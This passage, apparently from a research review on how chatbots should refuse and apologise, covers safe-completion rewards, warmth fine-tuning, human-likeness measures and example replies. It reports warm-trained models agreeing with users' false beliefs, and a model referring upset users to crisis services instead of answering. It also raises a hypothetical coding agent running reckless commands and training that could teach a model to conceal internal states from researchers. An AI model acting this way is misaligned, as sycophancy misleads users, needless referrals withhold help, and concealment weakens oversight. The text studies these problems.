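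In the new method, which they call safe completion, the model first learns from examples to choose one of three responses: a full answer, general guidance without the risky detail, or a polite refusal with a reason and alternatives. It then practises on prompts and receives a reward for each reply:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety would get a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with a good alternative might get 0.6, because the method counts a clear reason or a relevant alternative as help.

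To test the method, the researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers read replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model 30% of the time, with ties making up the rest. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. But an automatic grader found that the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor.

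The reviewers hadn't written the prompts, so their ratings don't show whether the people who asked would have accepted the refusals or tried again.

Safe completion may partly explain why "I'm sorry" became less common in OpenAI's refusals, since a stock refusal gets little reward. But the formula doesn't penalise apologies, and Yuan and colleagues' example GPT-5 reply starts with "Sorry". That reply also states which details it is leaving out before it offers general guidance, which avoids the main objection to partial answers.

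For some requests, no part of the answer is safe to give. Telling a user which street an old colleague lives on, but not the house number, would still breach the colleague's privacy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method better suited to such cases, which keeps the refusal and steers the rest of the reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Training a model to sound less human

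Developers could also train a chatbot to use more impersonal wording. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human a reply sounds by using GPT-2, a small older language model, to estimate how likely the reply is to follow "he said" or "she said" rather than "it said":

HumT = log [(P(reply after "he said") + P(reply after "she said")) / P(reply after "it said")]

"Hello!" scores above zero on this measure because people say it far more often than things do, and a block of computer code scores below zero. The measure uses only the first 300 characters, where an apology usually appears.

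Across more than 400,000 examples from datasets of preferences and chatbot use, people tended to prefer replies that sounded less human. In a smaller user study, people felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made replies longer and less informative, and that "I can imagine that feeling" could be misleading. Cheng and colleagues then used their measure of how human a reply sounds in preference training to make a model sound less human. They report that this didn't reduce the model's performance, and people preferred the new replies because they contained more information and were truer to what a language model can do.

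This seems to conflict with Kirk's month-long trial, in which people liked a moderately warm chatbot best. The situation may explain the difference, since a pleasantry can get in the way of a single factual answer but suit a daily chat. Human-sounding replies may also have lost partly because they were wordy, so the result doesn't show that people dislike a two-word apology.

HumT is also too broad a measure for removing only claims of feeling. The word "I" is one of the features most strongly linked to a high score, so training a model to lower its score would discourage "I gave you the wrong time" as well as "I feel terrible". Removing "I" seems to do little for trust, and "I gave you the wrong time" is a clearer admission of responsibility than "The earlier answer was wrong". A developer who wants to remove only claims of feeling would do better to train on pairs of replies that differ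 only in whether they contain one.

### Training a model to be warm

A developer could train a chatbot to be warmer in general so that it uses more empathic statements, but this may also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

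The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 11.9 points higher when the user mentioned feeling sad, and about 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The warm model writes that it is "so sorry to hear you're feeling that way" and then agrees. The paper's summary gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

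Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning itself probably didn't cause the warm models' losses. Telling a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, caused smaller and less consistent losses. The researchers point out that the problem has already affected a real product, since OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns about sycophancy.

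The warm training replies combined empathy, informal language, words like "we" and validation of the user. Validation may be a large part of the problem, because validating people is close to agreeing with them. A sentence like "I realise this may have cost you a trip" doesn't validate anything false, but nobody has trained a model on sentences of that kind alone.

#### A dispute over the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the damage comes from the training data rather than its tone. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the collection Ibrahim's team had used, with either the original replies or warm rewrites. The original replies often did as much harm as the warm ones. The Llama model's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either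 version. The researchers think this is because long conversations are poor training for answering single factual questions.

This is a fair warning about fine-tuning, but it doesn't rule out warmth as a cause. Ibrahim's cold models learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and did not get worse. Shi's team used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may be easier to damage. Their neutral replies were also the originals, while the warm ones had been rewritten, so the two sets differed in more than tone.

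Shi and colleagues also ran a second experiment, which gives some support to Ibrahim's side. They made a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. One version was warm throughout. The other matched the tone to the task: direct for maths, professional for medicine, firm when the user was wrong, and warm for emotional support. This table shows how they scored on a test of whether models stay honest under pressure:

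| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

A warm tone throughout lowered honesty in all three models, and matching the tone to the task gave better results each time. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. After being trained to match its tone to the task, the Llama model still resisted agreeing with users' opinions only 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%. When researchers rewarded empathy directly in a preliminary experiment with one other model, it became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

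They also tested how the models respond to upset users. Adding emotional remarks to medical questions lowered the original Llama model's accuracy from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. People in Tang's interviews had complained about similar misplaced referrals. After either kind of training on the smaller dataset, accuracy dropped by only about four points. A model can apparently learn to answer an upset person's question without being cold.

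It is also unclear whether warm training makes models less safe. Ibrahim's team included refusals among the replies they rewrote, and their warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training weakens models' resistance to adversarial prompts. In Shi's experiments, warm training raised the share of safe replies in some models and lowered it in others. A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse more warmly should test whether it still refuses harmful requests.

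Warmth is also hard to measure. Cheng and colleagues' warmth score, which Ibrahim's team used to check their training, compares how likely a reply is to come from someone like a friend or a stranger. When Shi's team used it to pick the more empathetic of two replies, it agreed with human raters only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Human raters did confirm that the models Ibrahim's team trained sounded warmer, but a developer who rewarded a high score might get friendlier words without more understanding of the user's problem.

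### Whether to train claims of feeling away

Developers have many ways to make a model claim fewer feelings. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists methods for making chatbots less human-like, drawn from earlier research and a crowdsourced study. These methods target five kinds of behaviour, one of which is producing text that suggests feelings or opinions. People disagree about whether a model becomes more or less honest when it stops mentioning feelings.

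The case for removing such claims is that they give people false impressions. Models' reports of feeling match their internal states poorly, and Kirk's participants became more inclined to think AI is conscious after a month with a warm chatbot. It seems sensible to leave out sentences that are probably inaccurate and can change what people believe.

The case against training out emotional language is that it may reflect internal states that affect the model's behavior. Suppose a coding agent tends to write "I'm panicking" shortly before it runs reckless commands. An engineer would want that warning whether or not the agent feels anything. If training removed only the words, the agent would still run reckless commands, but without the warning. Such training might also teach the model to conceal its internal states more generally, which would make it harder to study. Soligo and colleagues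 saw a similar risk in training models more capable than Gemma to stay calm.

If a model writes "I panicked" after every serious mistake, whatever its internal state, training it to drop the phrase hides nothing about that state. Researchers could check whether the training hides anything by measuring the relevant activation patterns before and after it. If the phrase disappeared while the pattern stayed just as strong and still predicted mistakes, the training would have hidden useful information.

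A developer can train a chatbot to leave feelings out of its apologies without training it to deny having any. Leaving them out isn't dishonest, just as a bank clerk who corrects a statement without mentioning her embarrassment isn't lying about it. But if the chatbot learns to answer every question about its feelings with a flat denial, it is making a claim that current methods can't confirm.

Training a model to sound less human could easily produce denials of having feelings. Cheng and colleagues give "I am an AI and do not have feelings" as an example of language that isn't very human-like, so a developer who rewarded low scores for human-likeness might also reward this answer. The training pairs would have to exclude it.

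A reasonable compromise is to train plain apologies, avoid training denials, and keep any information the emotional sentence might have carried. An agent that has failed repeatedly could write, "This is my third failed attempt, and the last two used the same fix." The user can check that, and it is a clearer reason to step in than "I'm panicking".

### The refusal and the correction, rewritten

No experiment has tested either of these replies as a whole, but research supports most of their parts. If a user asks for an old colleague's home address, the assistant could reply, "I can't look up private addresses, because that could put people at risk. You could write to her through her old employer."

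| Clause | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "I can't look up private addresses," | The user learns exactly what the chatbot won't do, which a silent partial answer would conceal. "I" has little effect on trust. |
| "because that could put people at risk." | People mind a refusal less when it comes with a reason. This one doesn't accuse the user, and it shows that "can't" refers to a rule, not a technical limit. |
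| "You could write to her through her old employer." | People prefer refusals that offer an alternative. "You could" also avoids presenting it as the more moral choice, which Li and colleagues count as an implicit judgement of the request. |

The assistant could tell the user who got the wrong closing time, "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong time. I read the summer timetable. The museum closes at five, and its website lists the winter hours."

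| Clause | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry," | People's trust in an artificial teammate recovered significantly only when it expressed regret. |
| "I gave you the wrong time." | This names the mistake and accepts the blame. In a plain chat window, an AI doctor that blamed the user regained less trust. |
| "I read the summer timetable." | People preferred an apology that explained this kind of mistake. The chatbot should include the explanation only if a record, such as its search results, supports it. |
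| "The museum closes at five," | This is what the user wanted to know. |
| "and its website lists the winter hours." | An apology can't show that the new time is right, so the user needs a way to check. |

The correction includes "I'm sorry" and the refusal doesn't, because the evidence that regret helps comes from apologies for mistakes. A developer could reasonably keep the phrase in refusals as a courtesy, since no experiment has shown that it harms users there. But Kim and Kim's results are a reason not to begin every training refusal with it.

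Neither reply contains an empathic statement, because it would be a guess about what the refusal or mistake meant to the user. If the user mentions that they found the museum closed, the chatbot can add "and you made the trip for nothing" after admitting the mistake.
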